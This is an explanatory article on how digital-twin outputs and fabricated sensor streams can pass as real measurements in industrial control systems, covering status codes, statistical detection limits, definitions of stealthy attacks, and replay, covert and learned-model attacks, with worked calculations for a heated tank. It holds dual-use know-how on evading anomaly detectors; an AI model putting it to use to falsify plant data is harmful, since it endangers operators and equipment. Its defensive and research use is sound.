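# Digital twins as a source of false sensor data: how simulated readings can pass as real and mislead machine-learning systems

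## Digital twins, sensor streams and the models that depend on them

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, such as a pump, aircraft engine or building, that is updated with data from the system's sensors. Engineers use twins to forecast how equipment will behave, estimate quantities that no instrument measures and generate training data for machine-learning models. For these uses, the twin's values must be close to what real sensors would report. Because of this similarity, a computed value can be mistaken for a new measurement. A controller or machine-learning model that receives it, directly or from a database, may then respond to or learn from an event that never happened.

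NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook for computer systems that monitor or drive physical equipment, lists inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents such systems may face. The purpose may be to disguise unauthorised changes or to make operators take inappropriate action. In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker who controls a digital twin could steer the real object while showing the operator a false replica of it. The UK government's guidance, *Digital Twin (official)* (2025), describes the risk from an adversary with access to a twin as "not yet clearly understood or defined".

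### What makes a model a twin

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from technology planning at NASA, and the idea draws on Michael Grieves's earlier work on managing products through their life cycle. No single definition has prevailed. One detailed definition, in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), describes a set of virtual constructs that mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, takes in new data from the system, can make predictions, and informs decisions.

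A digital twin represents one particular object, unlike an ordinary simulation, which can describe a general type. In the UK guidance's example, a manufacturer may have one template for a type of car, but every car it builds has its own twin. Two engines of the same design wear differently, and each engine's twin tracks that wear because it receives readings from that engine.

A digital twin differs from a one-way copy because data flows in both directions. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the research literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins, and found little on full twins. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains the distinction using a car. A design drawing on a computer is a digital model because it has no automatic link to any car. The speed and mileage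 on a digital dashboard form a digital shadow because they follow the car automatically but cannot alter it. A digital twin also sends data back automatically, so a change to the twin changes the car.

Definitions differ on how much must flow back from the twin to the physical system. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) counts recommendations and corrections as well as direct control, and the National Academies allow a human to make the decision. Under the UK definition, a twin may inform a control system, but that system must function safely without it. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses the term even more loosely. It describes a twin controlling the system under study as highly unlikely, for security reasons, and therefore presents a one-way shadow, but it keeps the word "twin".

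This dispute has limited bearing on false sensor data, because a model comes to resemble a particular system through the data it receives from that system, and a digital shadow receives all of that data. "Twin" is therefore used here for both digital twins and digital shadows.

The UK definition sets two further conditions. A twin must mimic its counterpart "without statistical bias", meaning that its outputs form a distribution centred on the true value, or at least one that contains the true value within a stated percentile. It must do so within a stated validation envelope, the range of conditions in which someone has checked it. A disconnected twin running on simulated inputs alone still counts as a twin, provided that its operators record which state it is in. The record is necessary because a single output of 20.8 degrees looks the same whether or not the twin was connected.

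### Projections and their ordinary uses

A projection is a reading, or a series of readings, that a twin computes for the present or the future. Forecasting is the most familiar use, and its pace varies with the equipment. In examples from the National Academies, a wind farm and its twin may exchange data in real time, while engineers may update an aircraft engine's twin only after a flight.

Projections of the present have two main uses. One is to fill gaps when a sensor drops out. If it is silent for ten minutes, the twin can compute the readings that would probably have arrived, so the plant's charts and calculations can continue. The other is to estimate what no sensor measures, such as the temperature at the centre of a vessel with probes only at its wall. The National Academies treat this second use as a standard task on the path from the physical system to the model.

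Twins also supply training data. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) explains that real data can be private, or expensive or dangerous to collect, and that examples with reliable labels are even scarcer. The paper compares several ways of filling this gap. An expert can add missing points by hand, but this is neither repeatable nor practical at scale. Solving a fixed equation is repeatable but gives the same answer every time, and a learning system needs varied data. Simulation that includes chance is systematic and produces that variety.

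Security researchers also use this technique. The Information Trust Institute's *Illinois uses “digital twins” to create more secure advanced manufacturing systems* (2019) describes twins that send simulated measurements over working implementations of industrial communication protocols, so that researchers can train software to recognise intrusions. The institute's director, David Nicol, says they do this because data from real attacks are scarce and their owners rarely share them. A legitimate laboratory tool already produces high-fidelity artificial readings in the format that a factory network would carry.

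Simulated readings may still not fully match real ones. Liu and David warn that simulated data are typically clean and often lack the noise, variability and rare events of real operation, and that adding artificial noise seldom makes up for this. Their warning concerns simulators in general, many of which have no live connection to what they represent. A twin that receives a machine's readings every second is more likely to reproduce the machine's noise, but only if its builders modelled that noise.

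### From the sensor to the training set

In a heated water tank, a temperature probe's electronics turn a small electrical signal into a number, such as 20.8 degrees above the surrounding air. A programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, compares that number with a target and sends a command to the heater. The Information Trust Institute notes that engineers write the controller's program to react as though the measurement were very recent.

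The controller, or a gateway that collects readings from many devices, passes the number to the plant's wider network. A common standard for this step is OPC Unified Architecture, from an industry body called the OPC Foundation. Each value travels with a status code describing its quality and two timestamps, one from the source and one from the server that passes it on. The OPC Foundation's *DataValue* requires a server that obtains a value from another server to forward the source timestamp unchanged, so the last recipient in a chain still has the original. But the timestamp is a field in a message, so it is only as reliable as the device or program that wrote it.

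A database, which plant engineers call a historian, then stores the reading as one row in a sensor stream, the time-ordered series from that probe. A live model, perhaps one that predicts heater failure, takes the last hour of readings and returns a score. Engineers also export months of readings as a training set for the next version of the model. Both the model and the training program receive only numbers and times, possibly with the status codes, and have no direct contact with the tank.

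The twin itself also receives the sensor stream. Alcaraz and Lopez (2022), in *Digital Twin*, divide a twin into four layers: devices that capture readings, software that normalises and synchronises them, models, and displays. They argue that a loss of data integrity in the device layer can degrade the synchronisation and simulations in the layers above and lead to invalid decisions about the physical equipment.

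### The tank as a running example

A single equation is enough to describe the tank. Let x[k] be its temperature above the surroundings at step k. One step later the temperature is

x[k+1] = a·x[k] + u[k] + w[k]

The constant a is the fraction of the tank's excess temperature that remains from one step to the next. The control input u[k] is the warming that the heater supplies. The last term, w[k], is a random disturbance, such as a draught or a slug of cold feed water. It has mean zero and variance 1 and is independent of earlier disturbances. Where a calculation needs a full distribution, we assume w[k] is normal.

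Suppose a is 0.9 and the heater supplies a constant 2 degrees per step. The tank's temperature then settles around 20 degrees, because 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20. Disturbances make it vary around that level with variance 1/(1 − a²), or 5.26, a standard deviation of about 2.3 degrees.

The operator knows u[k], because the plant's own controller issued it, and has estimated a and the variance of the disturbance from past records. Nobody knows w[k] in advance or observes x[k] directly. The operator receives y[k], the number in the sensor stream. Real probes add some error, but this example leaves it out, so y[k] equals x[k] if nobody has interfered.

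A *state estimate* is the best available guess at x[k], given the readings and inputs so far. With a perfect probe it is simply the latest reading; with a noisy one, an estimator strikes a balance between the reading and the model's prediction. The *residual* is the difference between a reading and the value that the model predicted for it:

r[k+1] = y[k+1] − (a·y[k] + u[k])

If the last reading was 20.0, the prediction is also 20.0, so a reading of 20.8 leaves a residual of 0.8. When the data is genuine and the probe is perfect, the residual equals the disturbance w[k], so the operator can recover it afterwards.

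A *detector* is a rule or a learned model that decides whether a stream is genuine or normal. All detectors receive the readings, and some also receive the control inputs. A simple rule for the tank raises an alarm whenever the residual is above 3 or below −3. A *false alarm* is an alarm on genuine, normal data. This rule raises one on 0.27 per cent of such readings, or about four a day at one reading a minute. A threshold of 4 would cut that to roughly one every eleven days.

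A higher threshold causes more *missed detections*, cases in which something is wrong but the detector raises no alarm. Suppose that the probe suddenly begins to read 2 degrees too high. The first wrong reading has a residual of 2 plus the ordinary disturbance, which a threshold of 3 misses about 84 per cent of the time and a threshold of 4 misses about 98 per cent of the time. From the next reading onward, the error adds only 2 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.2 degrees, to the residual, because the prediction now starts from a reading that is also 2 degrees too high. A rule that examines one residual at a time can therefore barely detect a lasting error of this size, even with a perfect model of the tank.

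The tank's twin uses the same equation with the operator's estimate of a. For a forecast, it sets the disturbances to zero and computes the most likely path. The forecast error has a variance of 1 after one step and 1.81 after two, and approaches 5.26 as the forecast lengthens. To produce a realistic series, the twin draws disturbances from a random number generator. If the estimate of a is exact, the resulting temperatures rise and fall by the same amounts and at the same pace as the tank's, but at different moments. After a long run without fresh data, the typical gap between twin and tank is about 3.2 degrees. The series matches the tank's general behaviour but not its current temperature, a distinction that formal measures of similarity define precisely.

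### Four entries that look alike

Suppose the historian contains the value 20.8 for a certain minute. That value could have come about in four ways, and the OPC Foundation's standard has status codes for some of them.

| Entry | How the value 20.8 came about | Status code it would carry |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reading | The tank was at 20.8 degrees and the probe measured it | Good |
| Faulty reading | The tank was at 22.8 degrees and the probe read 2 degrees low | Uncertain, with a calibration code, if the device registers the fault; otherwise Good |
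| Labelled simulated reading | The twin computed the value and the software marked it as simulated | Uncertain, with a code for simulated values |
| Fabricated reading | A recording, a model or a person supplied the value, and it arrived as a current measurement | Usually Good |

A faulty reading is still physically connected to the tank, whereas a fabricated one may not be. If the tank warms by 5 degrees, a faulty reading also rises by roughly 5 degrees. Readings can be fabricated without malice. A value the twin generates to fill a gap is harmless while it is labelled as such, but it becomes a fabricated reading when a later program stores it as an ordinary measurement.

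A reading can easily lose the label that shows where it came from. In the OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes*, simulated values fall under Uncertain, but a value typed in by hand after the input is disconnected can fall under Good, with a sub-code for the override. Cognite's *Status codes* documents a commercial platform for storing industrial time series. By default, the platform returns only Good values, which keeps properly labelled simulated values out of a training set. It also omits the codes unless the user requests them, so a hand-typed override can reach the user as a number with no status code.

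Users can also switch the filter off. In Cognite's example, three good readings of 1, 2 and 3 average 2.0. If the user chooses to treat uncertain values as good, the calculation includes a fourth, uncertain reading of 4, and the average rises to 2.5.

A missing status code causes a different problem. Cognite's platform treats a value without a status as Good, and the OPC Foundation's JSON format for sending readings omits the status field when the value is Good. So a recipient cannot tell a reading that its source marked as Good from one whose warning was lost on the way.

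## What it means for false data to be indistinguishable

When a status code is missing or wrong, the recipient has to rely on the readings to tell whether a stream is real. Whether a fabricated stream can be detected depends on the detector, the number of readings it receives, and what other information comes with them, such as the heater commands or a second probe's readings. The same stream can pass a simple alarm rule for months and fail a better test within an hour. A claim that simulated data are "indistinguishable" from real data is therefore incomplete without these details.

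### Matching the histogram, the sequence and the response to inputs

The easiest property to imitate is one sensor's histogram, the count of how often each value occurs. Shuffling a long record of genuine temperatures from the heated tank leaves the histogram unchanged. But each temperature in the real tank depends heavily on the one before it, and shuffling removes that dependence. The variance of the residual rises from 1 to 5.26 × (1 + 0.9²), or 9.5, so the alarm rule with a threshold of 3 goes off on about a third of the readings.

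Matching the joint behaviour of all the sensors over time is harder. Every possible run of readings across all the sensors must be as likely in the fabricated data as in the genuine data. A fabricated stream that meets this condition is a *statistical duplicate*. Simulating each sensor accurately on its own is not enough. For example, two separate simulations might supply the readings for two temperature probes in the same well-stirred tank. Each stream can rise and fall at the right pace, but the two will typically differ by about 3.2 degrees, whereas genuine probes would agree to within their measurement error.

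If a detector also receives the control inputs, the fabricated readings must respond to them correctly. When the operator raises the heater setting from 2 to 2.5 degrees per step, the real tank climbs towards 25 degrees, because 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25, while a recording made under the old setting stays near 20. A detector that receives only temperatures, and is set to accept 20 degrees as normal, has no basis for an alarm. If it also receives the heater commands, the residuals will be on average 0.5 too low. A replay can fail in this way, but a twin that receives the same commands will climb with the tank, unless the operator adds a secret component to the input.

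### A limit on every detector

Let P be the probability distribution of genuine streams of a given length, and Q that of fabricated streams of the same length. The *total variation distance* between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of streams. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no streams in common.

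Any detector, however complicated, divides the possible streams into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. Call the first set A. The false alarm probability is P(A), the miss probability is 1 − Q(A), and so

false alarm + miss = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

This limit applies to any detector that works from the same data, whether it is a threshold rule, a neural network or something not yet invented. A detector that ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random 30 per cent of the time has a false alarm probability of 0.3 and a miss probability of 0.7, which sum to 1. If the total variation distance (TV) is zero, no detector can achieve a lower sum. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) gives the same limit as an error probability, which is at least ½(1 − TV) for the best possible test between two distributions. At a distance of 0.2, the best test would judge 60 per cent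 of streams correctly if genuine and fabricated ones were equally common.

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test with the best trade-off between the two kinds of error raises an alarm when the ratio of the observed stream's probability under Q to its probability under P exceeds a threshold. An operator needs both distributions to apply this test exactly. Past records give a fair estimate of P, but Q depends on whoever or whatever produced the false data. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, treat Q as unknown for this reason. A small distance between P and Q guarantees that every detector performs badly, but because the operator doesn't know Q, the detector in a particular plant may also perform badly when the distance is large.

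### How evidence accumulates

The total variation distance is awkward to calculate for long streams. A second measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is easier to handle:

D(Q‖P) = the average, over fabricated streams, of log [Q(stream)/P(stream)]

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the readings are independent, a stream's divergence is the sum of its readings' divergences, so the divergence shows how quickly evidence builds up.

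If readings are independent and Gaussian with a known standard deviation, and the fabricated ones are 0.1 standard deviations too high, the divergence is ½ × 0.1², or 0.005 nats per reading. The tank's residuals behave this way when a false temperature stream stays 1 degree too high.

The best test for such a shift averages n readings and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The average of n genuine readings has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the shift equals 0.1√n of these standard deviations. For a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold must be 3.72 standard deviations above the genuine mean. To detect 95 per cent of false streams, the threshold must also be 1.64 standard deviations below the fabricated mean. The threshold can meet both conditions when 0.1√n = 5.36, which requires about 2,880 readings, or 48 minutes at one reading per second. An operator running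 the test on consecutive batches would get a false alarm about once every eleven months.

For the same stream, the alarm rate of the rule with a threshold of 3 rises only from 0.27 to 0.28 per cent. Detection depends just as much on the length of the record, because the number of readings the best test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. At the same error rates, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes 12 minutes to detect, and a shift of 0.01 takes more than three days.

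| Readings, shifted by 0.1 | Time at one a second | Total divergence (nats) | Total variation distance | Smallest possible false alarm + miss | Lower bound from the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 1 min 40 s | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| 400 | 6 min 40 s | 2 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.068 |
| 2,880 | 48 min | 14.4 | 0.993 | 0.007 | Below 0.000001 |

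The last column uses two lower bounds on the sum of the two error probabilities, 1 − √(D/2) and ½exp(−D), where D is the total divergence. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks in Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses these bounds to justify the divergence as a measure of stealthiness. The first is stronger for short records and the second for long ones. Both hold for any number of readings, but the table shows that they can fall far below the true limit.

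The *Chernoff–Stein lemma* applies to very long records. At a fixed detection rate, the lowest achievable false alarm rate falls roughly as exp(−n·D), where D is now the divergence per reading. At 0.005 nats, this approximation gives a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 after about 1,840 readings. But a test of that length with that false alarm rate detects only 72 per cent of the shifted streams, and detecting 95 per cent takes over a thousand more readings. Patil and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the search for a better measure over short periods to future work.

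The divergence also depends on the order of Q and P. Suppose that a random 1 per cent of genuine readings are electrical glitches, and that a twin reproduces everything except the glitches. Liu and David warn about this kind of gap when they say that simulated data often lack rare events. The divergence D(Q‖P) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per reading. The best detector flags a run of readings as false if it contains no glitches, and its false alarm rate drops below 1 in 10,000 after 917 readings. If the twin instead sometimes produced a value that genuine data never contain, the divergence would be infinite, because a single such reading would prove the data false.

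### Where the divergence comes from

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, split the divergence into two parts for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The first measures how far each residual's own distribution is from its distribution in genuine data. The second measures how much information earlier residuals give about the next one, which is zero in genuine data because the residuals are independent of one another.

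The shuffled record from the tank has both faults. Its residuals have a variance of 9.5 instead of 1, which contributes 3.14 nats per reading. Each residual is also correlated with the one before it, which adds 0.30. The total divergence is 3.43 nats per reading, so a handful of readings is enough to expose the record as false. That total is nearly 700 times the divergence of the shifted stream, even though only the shuffled record has a perfect histogram.

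False data can also show up in the relation between sensors. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes joint detection, which tests all the measurements together, from local detection, which tests one sensor in isolation. Suppose that each of two probes in the tank has a random error with a variance of 0.1, and that someone adds further random error, with a variance of 0.5, to the first probe. By the paper's formulas, the divergence is about 0.63 nats for one simultaneous pair of readings, but only about 0.002 nats for a reading from the first probe alone. The tank's own variation hides the extra error in the first probe's readings, but the second probe measures the same variation, so comparing the two makes the error easier to detect.

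Extra data can never reduce the divergence, so the best possible detector does at least as well with more sensors or a longer record. A particular detector may still get worse, for instance if its designers have too few examples to train it on the extra inputs.

### Definitions of stealthiness

Bai and colleagues call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector ever has a detection probability higher than its false alarm probability. They prove that an attack meets this condition exactly when the divergence between the attacked and normal readings is zero for records of every length.

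Since few false streams will match perfectly, they also define a graded version. An attack is *ε-stealthy* if no detector can keep its miss probability below a fixed level at all times while making its false alarm rate fall faster, in the long run, than exp(−εk) after k readings. This requires a long-run divergence of at most ε per reading. That is also sufficient if the readings are ergodic, meaning roughly that their long-run averages settle to the same values in every run.

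By this definition, the stream with the 0.1 shift is ε-stealthy for ε = 0.005, even though a good test exposes it in 48 minutes. The definition limits how fast evidence accumulates but not the total. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, object that such an attack may be detected given enough time. They propose a stronger definition with a fixed margin, which requires every detector's false alarm and miss probabilities to add up to at least 1 − ε at all times. Their detector receives the controller's internal state as well as the readings. In the 2023 paper, they state the margin as a difference, so the detection probability may never exceed the false alarm probability by more than ε.

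The fixed-margin definition requires the total variation distance to stay at or below ε however long the record becomes. With a margin of 0.05, the shifted stream passes after one reading, when the distance is 0.040, and fails after two, when it is 0.056. Khazraei and Pajic also show that a stream meets the definition if the divergence never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)). For a margin of 0.05, that limit is 0.0025 nats for the entire record.

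A false stream can meet the stronger definition if its error does not keep producing new evidence. Suppose that a twin replaces the tank's probe and makes its first reading 0.1 degrees too warm, but follows the tank's equation exactly from then on. Only the first residual is wrong. The total variation distance is 0.040 after one reading and still 0.040 after a million, within the margin of 0.05. (The divergence is 0.005 nats, above the 0.0025 limit, so that condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

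False data can be indistinguishable from real data only when there is noise, because random variation allows different sequences of readings to be equally plausible. Khazraei and Pajic note that in a system with no disturbances or measurement error, only one sequence would be correct, so even a tiny change to the readings could in theory be detected.

### Discriminative scores

Developers who generate artificial time series rarely know the true distributions, so they cannot calculate either distance. Many report a *discriminative score* instead. They train a classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic series, then measure its accuracy on series not used in training. The score is the difference between that accuracy and 50 per cent. A score of 0 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 0.5 means it was always right.

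*Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2019) popularised the measure. Its generator scored 0.236, or 73.6 per cent classifier accuracy, on household energy and climate measurements with 28 variables. *Diffusion-TS* (Yuan and Qiao, 2024) reported 0.122 on the same data, or 62.2 per cent accuracy. On simple sine waves, the two methods scored 0.011 and 0.006. These generators learn from collections of past series and are not twins of a particular system, but developers could apply the same score to a twin's output.

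A discriminative score sets a lower limit on the total variation distance but no upper limit. Sampling error aside, a score of 0.122 means that the distance is at least twice that, or 0.244. A score of zero means only that the distance is at least zero, which is true of any two distributions. The classifier may have had too little training data, or its design may have made it insensitive to the difference that matters, so a different classifier could succeed on the same series. Establishing indistinguishability would require ruling out every possible detector, as the definitions of stealthiness do.

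Both papers' headline results are also limited by their short windows of 24 time steps. Over 24 readings, even the best possible classifier would give the stream with the 0.1 shift a score of 0.097, better than the published figures for the energy data. But if a classifier correctly labels 62.2 per cent of real windows and the same share of synthetic ones, a majority vote over 101 independent windows from one source would be right about 99.4 per cent of the time. The energy measurements arrive every ten minutes, so collecting 101 windows would take about 17 days.

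The score also reflects only the data that the classifier receives. If the training data contain temperatures but no heater commands, a low score is not evidence that the synthetic temperatures respond correctly to the heater. A generator that copied genuine records could also score close to zero, even though all its readings would be replays.

### A perfect twin with its own noise

Even a false stream that satisfies the strictest definition can be useless as a measurement. A perfect twin of the tank would have the exact value of a and the exact distribution of the disturbances, and it would receive every heater command. If it took over from the probe, starting at the last genuine temperature, it would generate its own random disturbances from then on.

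Given the heater commands, the twin's stream has exactly the same distribution as the readings a healthy tank would have sent. The total variation distance and the divergence are therefore zero for a record of any length. The stream is strictly stealthy, so no detector that uses only the readings and the commands can do better than a random guess.

Yet the twin's readings are almost always wrong about the tank's current temperature. The difference between twin and tank has a variance of 2 after one step and 3.62 after two, and the typical gap grows towards 3.2 degrees. In the long run, the two agree to within half a degree about 12 per cent of the time and to within a twentieth of a degree about 1 per cent. These agreements are coincidences, and the stream doesn't show when they occur.

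The error becomes more serious if the real system changes. Suppose the heating element burns out while the controller keeps requesting 2 degrees of warming per step. After 22 steps, the real tank has cooled from 20 degrees above its surroundings to about 2. The twin receives the same commands, keeps simulating a working heater, and reports temperatures around 20 degrees above the surroundings. This stream would contain no evidence of the failure for a model that uses it to predict heater failure.

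Ye and colleagues measure these two properties separately. The divergence measures how far the readings depart from their normal distribution, and *mutual information* measures how much they reveal about the system's actual state. The attackers in their model add random noise to genuine readings. In the example with two probes, the added noise reduces the first probe's information about the tank's temperature from 1.99 nats to 1.14. Removing more information would take more noise, which would be easier to detect. A perfect twin avoids this tradeoff because it replaces the readings entirely. With a constant heater setting, its divergence and mutual information are both zero once the effect of the shared starting temperature has faded.

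Bai and colleagues appear to contradict this with a proof that a strictly stealthy attacker cannot degrade the controller's estimate of the system's state. In their model, however, the attacker alters the control inputs and does not tamper with the sensors, so readings that match the normal distribution still come from the physical system. When a twin supplies the readings, they can match that distribution without coming from the physical system.

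Further information about the real tank can make the false data distinguishable again. If the operator had a second, genuine probe whose error had a standard deviation of about 0.3 degrees, they could compare the two streams directly. The twin's sequence would still be flawless, but its readings would typically differ from the probe's by about 3 degrees.

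## How accurate a copy has to be

Unlike the perfect twin of the heated tank, real models contain only estimates of *a* and of the distribution of the disturbances. Anyone fabricating readings has to work from a recording, design documents or a model fitted to observations, and errors in these sources limit how long the false readings can pass as real.

### What each method requires

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, compare attacks on control systems by three resources: advance knowledge of the system, access to its data, and the means to alter that data or disrupt the system in another way. A replay attack requires no knowledge of the system, because the attacker copies the sensor stream and later overwrites the live readings with the copy. Teixeira and colleagues note that Stuxnet, malware that targeted an industrial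 control system, could record and manipulate data on the system's network.

A long replay can be statistically flawless while conditions stay the same, because its readings came from the real tank, but a change in the heater setting can expose it. A short recording played in a loop can also have the wrong variance. The average square of 20 recorded disturbances differs from their true variance by more than 10 per cent about three times out of four, and repeating the loop never corrects the difference.

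A *covert attack* requires far more knowledge. In an early version that R. S. Smith published in 2011, the attacker alters the commands to the equipment, uses a model to calculate the effect, and subtracts that effect from the readings. If the altered commands make the tank 10 degrees hotter, the operator receives temperatures 10 degrees below the true ones, so the readings look normal. Teixeira and colleagues say this attack requires full knowledge of the physical system, its controller and its detector, and access to every sensor and actuator channel.

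*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) cites Smith's work as an example of a *statistical-duplicate attack*, in which the attacker knows the system completely and can generate a statistical duplicate of any length. Smith's method and a twin that replaces the probe both need an exact model, although Smith's method leaves the tank's real disturbances in the readings and the twin generates its own. Khojasteh and colleagues argue that attackers often lack such a model, so they study an attacker who learns it by observation. This requires more skill than a replay but less prior knowledge than a statistical duplicate.

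### The residual of an imperfect twin

The system in their main analysis follows the same equation as the tank. Everyone knows the form of the equation and the variance of the disturbances, but only the operator knows a. The attacker first observes the readings and control inputs for L steps and calculates an estimate, â. The attacker then takes over both channels, sending harmful commands to the equipment and fabricated readings to the operator. Each fabricated reading, v, follows the learned equation:

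v[k+1] = â·v[k] + u[k] + w'[k]

Here u[k] is the operator's command, which the attacker can read, and w'[k] is a random number with the same distribution as a genuine disturbance. The operator subtracts the prediction of the correct equation and obtains the residual:

v[k+1] − (a·v[k] + u[k]) = w'[k] + (â − a)·v[k]

The control input cancels because the attacker's model receives the same commands as the operator's. The term w' has the same distribution as a genuine disturbance, so it can't be used to detect the false data. Any evidence that the data is false must come from (â − a)·v, the error in the coefficient multiplied by the latest fabricated reading.

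Larger readings therefore make the same error easier to detect. Suppose the heater supplies a constant 2 degrees per step and the attacker's model uses 0.91 instead of 0.9. Its temperatures settle around 22.2 degrees instead of 20, and its residuals are 0.22 too high on average. A test that averages about 580 residuals detects this shift 95 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the model has the correct average temperature, it can only be wrong about how quickly the temperature returns to that average. The error then multiplies the reading's distance from the average, not the whole reading, and that distance is usually a few degrees at most.

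The same calculation works for a covert attack, except that the error multiplies the deviation the attacker is hiding. If a coefficient is wrong by 0.01, hiding a deviation of 10 degrees shifts each residual by 0.1, the same shift that the best test took 48 minutes to detect.

| Method | Knowledge of the model | Residual that the operator calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | None | Recorded disturbance + (recorded input − current input) |
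| Learned model | Estimated by observation | New random disturbance + (â − a) × fabricated reading |
| Statistical duplicate | Exact | New random disturbance |
| Covert attack | Exact in theory | Real disturbance − (â − a) × hidden deviation |

### Two tests for the same error

The choice of test strongly affects how soon an operator can detect an error in the coefficient. Suppose a controller holds the tank at a target temperature by reducing the heating by 0.5 degrees per step for every degree above the target and increasing it by the same amount for every degree below. Readings are now measured from the target. The true coefficient is 0.9, but the attacker's model uses 1.0.

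In the false stream, half of any deviation from the target remains after one step, because 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. This 0.5 is the *closed-loop coefficient*, which combines the system's own behaviour with the controller's response. The fabricated readings have a variance of 1/(1 − 0.5²), or 1.33. The variance of the residual is therefore 1 + 0.1² × 1.33, or 1.013, which is 1.3 per cent higher than for genuine data.

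Khojasteh and colleagues use a test that compares the average squared residual with the known variance of the disturbances. For n genuine readings, random variation typically shifts this average by about √(2/n), its standard error. The rise of 0.0133 equals three standard errors when n is about 101,000, which takes 28 hours at one reading per second.

A different test multiplies each residual by the previous reading and averages the products. In genuine data, the average is close to zero because each new disturbance is independent of the earlier temperature. In the false stream, it is 0.1 × 1.33, or 0.133. The standard error is √(1.33/n), so the average is three standard errors from zero after 675 readings, or about 11 minutes.

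| Error in the coefficient | Rise in residual variance | Variance test, at one reading a second | Correlation test, at one reading a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 101,000 readings (28 hours) | 675 readings (11 minutes) |
| 0.05 | 0.33% | 1.6 million (19 days) | 2,700 (45 minutes) |
| 0.01 | 0.013% | 1.0 billion (32 years) | 67,500 (19 hours) |

The table keeps the variance of the fabricated readings at 1.33. The gap between the two tests widens for smaller errors because the variance test depends on the square of the error, while the correlation test depends on the error itself. If the error is halved, the variance test needs 16 times as many readings and the correlation test needs four times as many.

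These record lengths are only for comparing the tests, because with a threshold of three standard errors, each test would catch the false stream only about half the time. To detect 95 per cent of such streams with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the correlation test needs about 2,160 readings and the variance test about 324,000.

An operator might also use a fixed tolerance instead of tightening the threshold as data accumulates. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, which Khojasteh and colleagues use in their simulations, a rise of 1.3 per cent will not trigger the variance test even after years of data. Their results on deception apply to the variance test, and they leave finding the best detector to future work.

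### How long an attacker has to observe

Khojasteh and colleagues prove that, over a long test, the attacker escapes the variance test whenever the error in â is smaller than √(t/m). Here t is the test's tolerance and m is the mean square of the fabricated readings. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a mean square of 1.33, any error below 0.27 is small enough. They also prove a lower limit on the probability of deception for an attacker who estimates a by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data:

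probability of deception ≥ 1 − 2/(1 + t/m)^(L/2)

With the same values, the formula guarantees nothing for fewer than 20 observations, at least 67 per cent for 50 and at least 95 per cent for 100. An attacker who records one reading per second would have 100 observations in less than two minutes.

In simulations, Khojasteh and colleagues ran this attack 500 times against a controller that cancelled most of each deviation. A model learned from 8 observations passed the variance test more often than a looped replay of 20 readings did. With 400 observations, the attack's success rate approached 100 per cent as the test period grew. On a system with two interacting variables, a model learned from 40 observations also did better than a replayed recording of 50.

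Their upper limit on deception applies to any learning method. They assume that a could initially lie anywhere between −R and R with equal probability. If the recording supplies I bits of information about a, and e is the largest error that escapes the test, then

probability of deception ≤ (I + 1)/log₂(R/e)

The denominator is roughly the number of bits needed to locate the value of a precisely enough. This limit can be very loose. In one of Khojasteh and colleagues' examples, R is 0.9 and e is about 0.33, so the denominator is 1.44 bits. Even if the recording supplies no information, the formula allows a success rate of up to 69 per cent, but guessing the middle of the range succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. They acknowledge the gap between their upper and lower limits, and suggest that narrower assumptions about the controller or the learning method might reduce it.

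In the correlation test, a typical error reaches three standard errors when the false stream is nine times as long as the recording it was based on. With a disturbance variance of 1, the typical error of a least-squares estimate is about 1/√(L·m), where L is the number of observations in the recording and m is the mean square of the readings. After n false readings, the evidence in standard errors is the error multiplied by √(n·m). This is about √(n/L) if the readings vary by similar amounts in both periods, because the mean square cancels. For example, an error of 0.1 is typical after 75 observations, and the test needs 675 false readings for that error to reach three standard errors.

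Khazraei and Pajic's fixed-margin definition is stricter and requires a much longer recording. If the recording has L readings, a typical least-squares error produces a divergence of about ½·n/L nats over n false readings. A recording 200 times as long as the false stream therefore keeps the divergence within 0.0025 nats, which is sufficient for a margin of 0.05. If the model has 50 coefficients to estimate instead of one, the average divergence is about 50 times as large, so the recording has to be 10,000 times as long as the false stream. These figures assume that the form of the model is correct.

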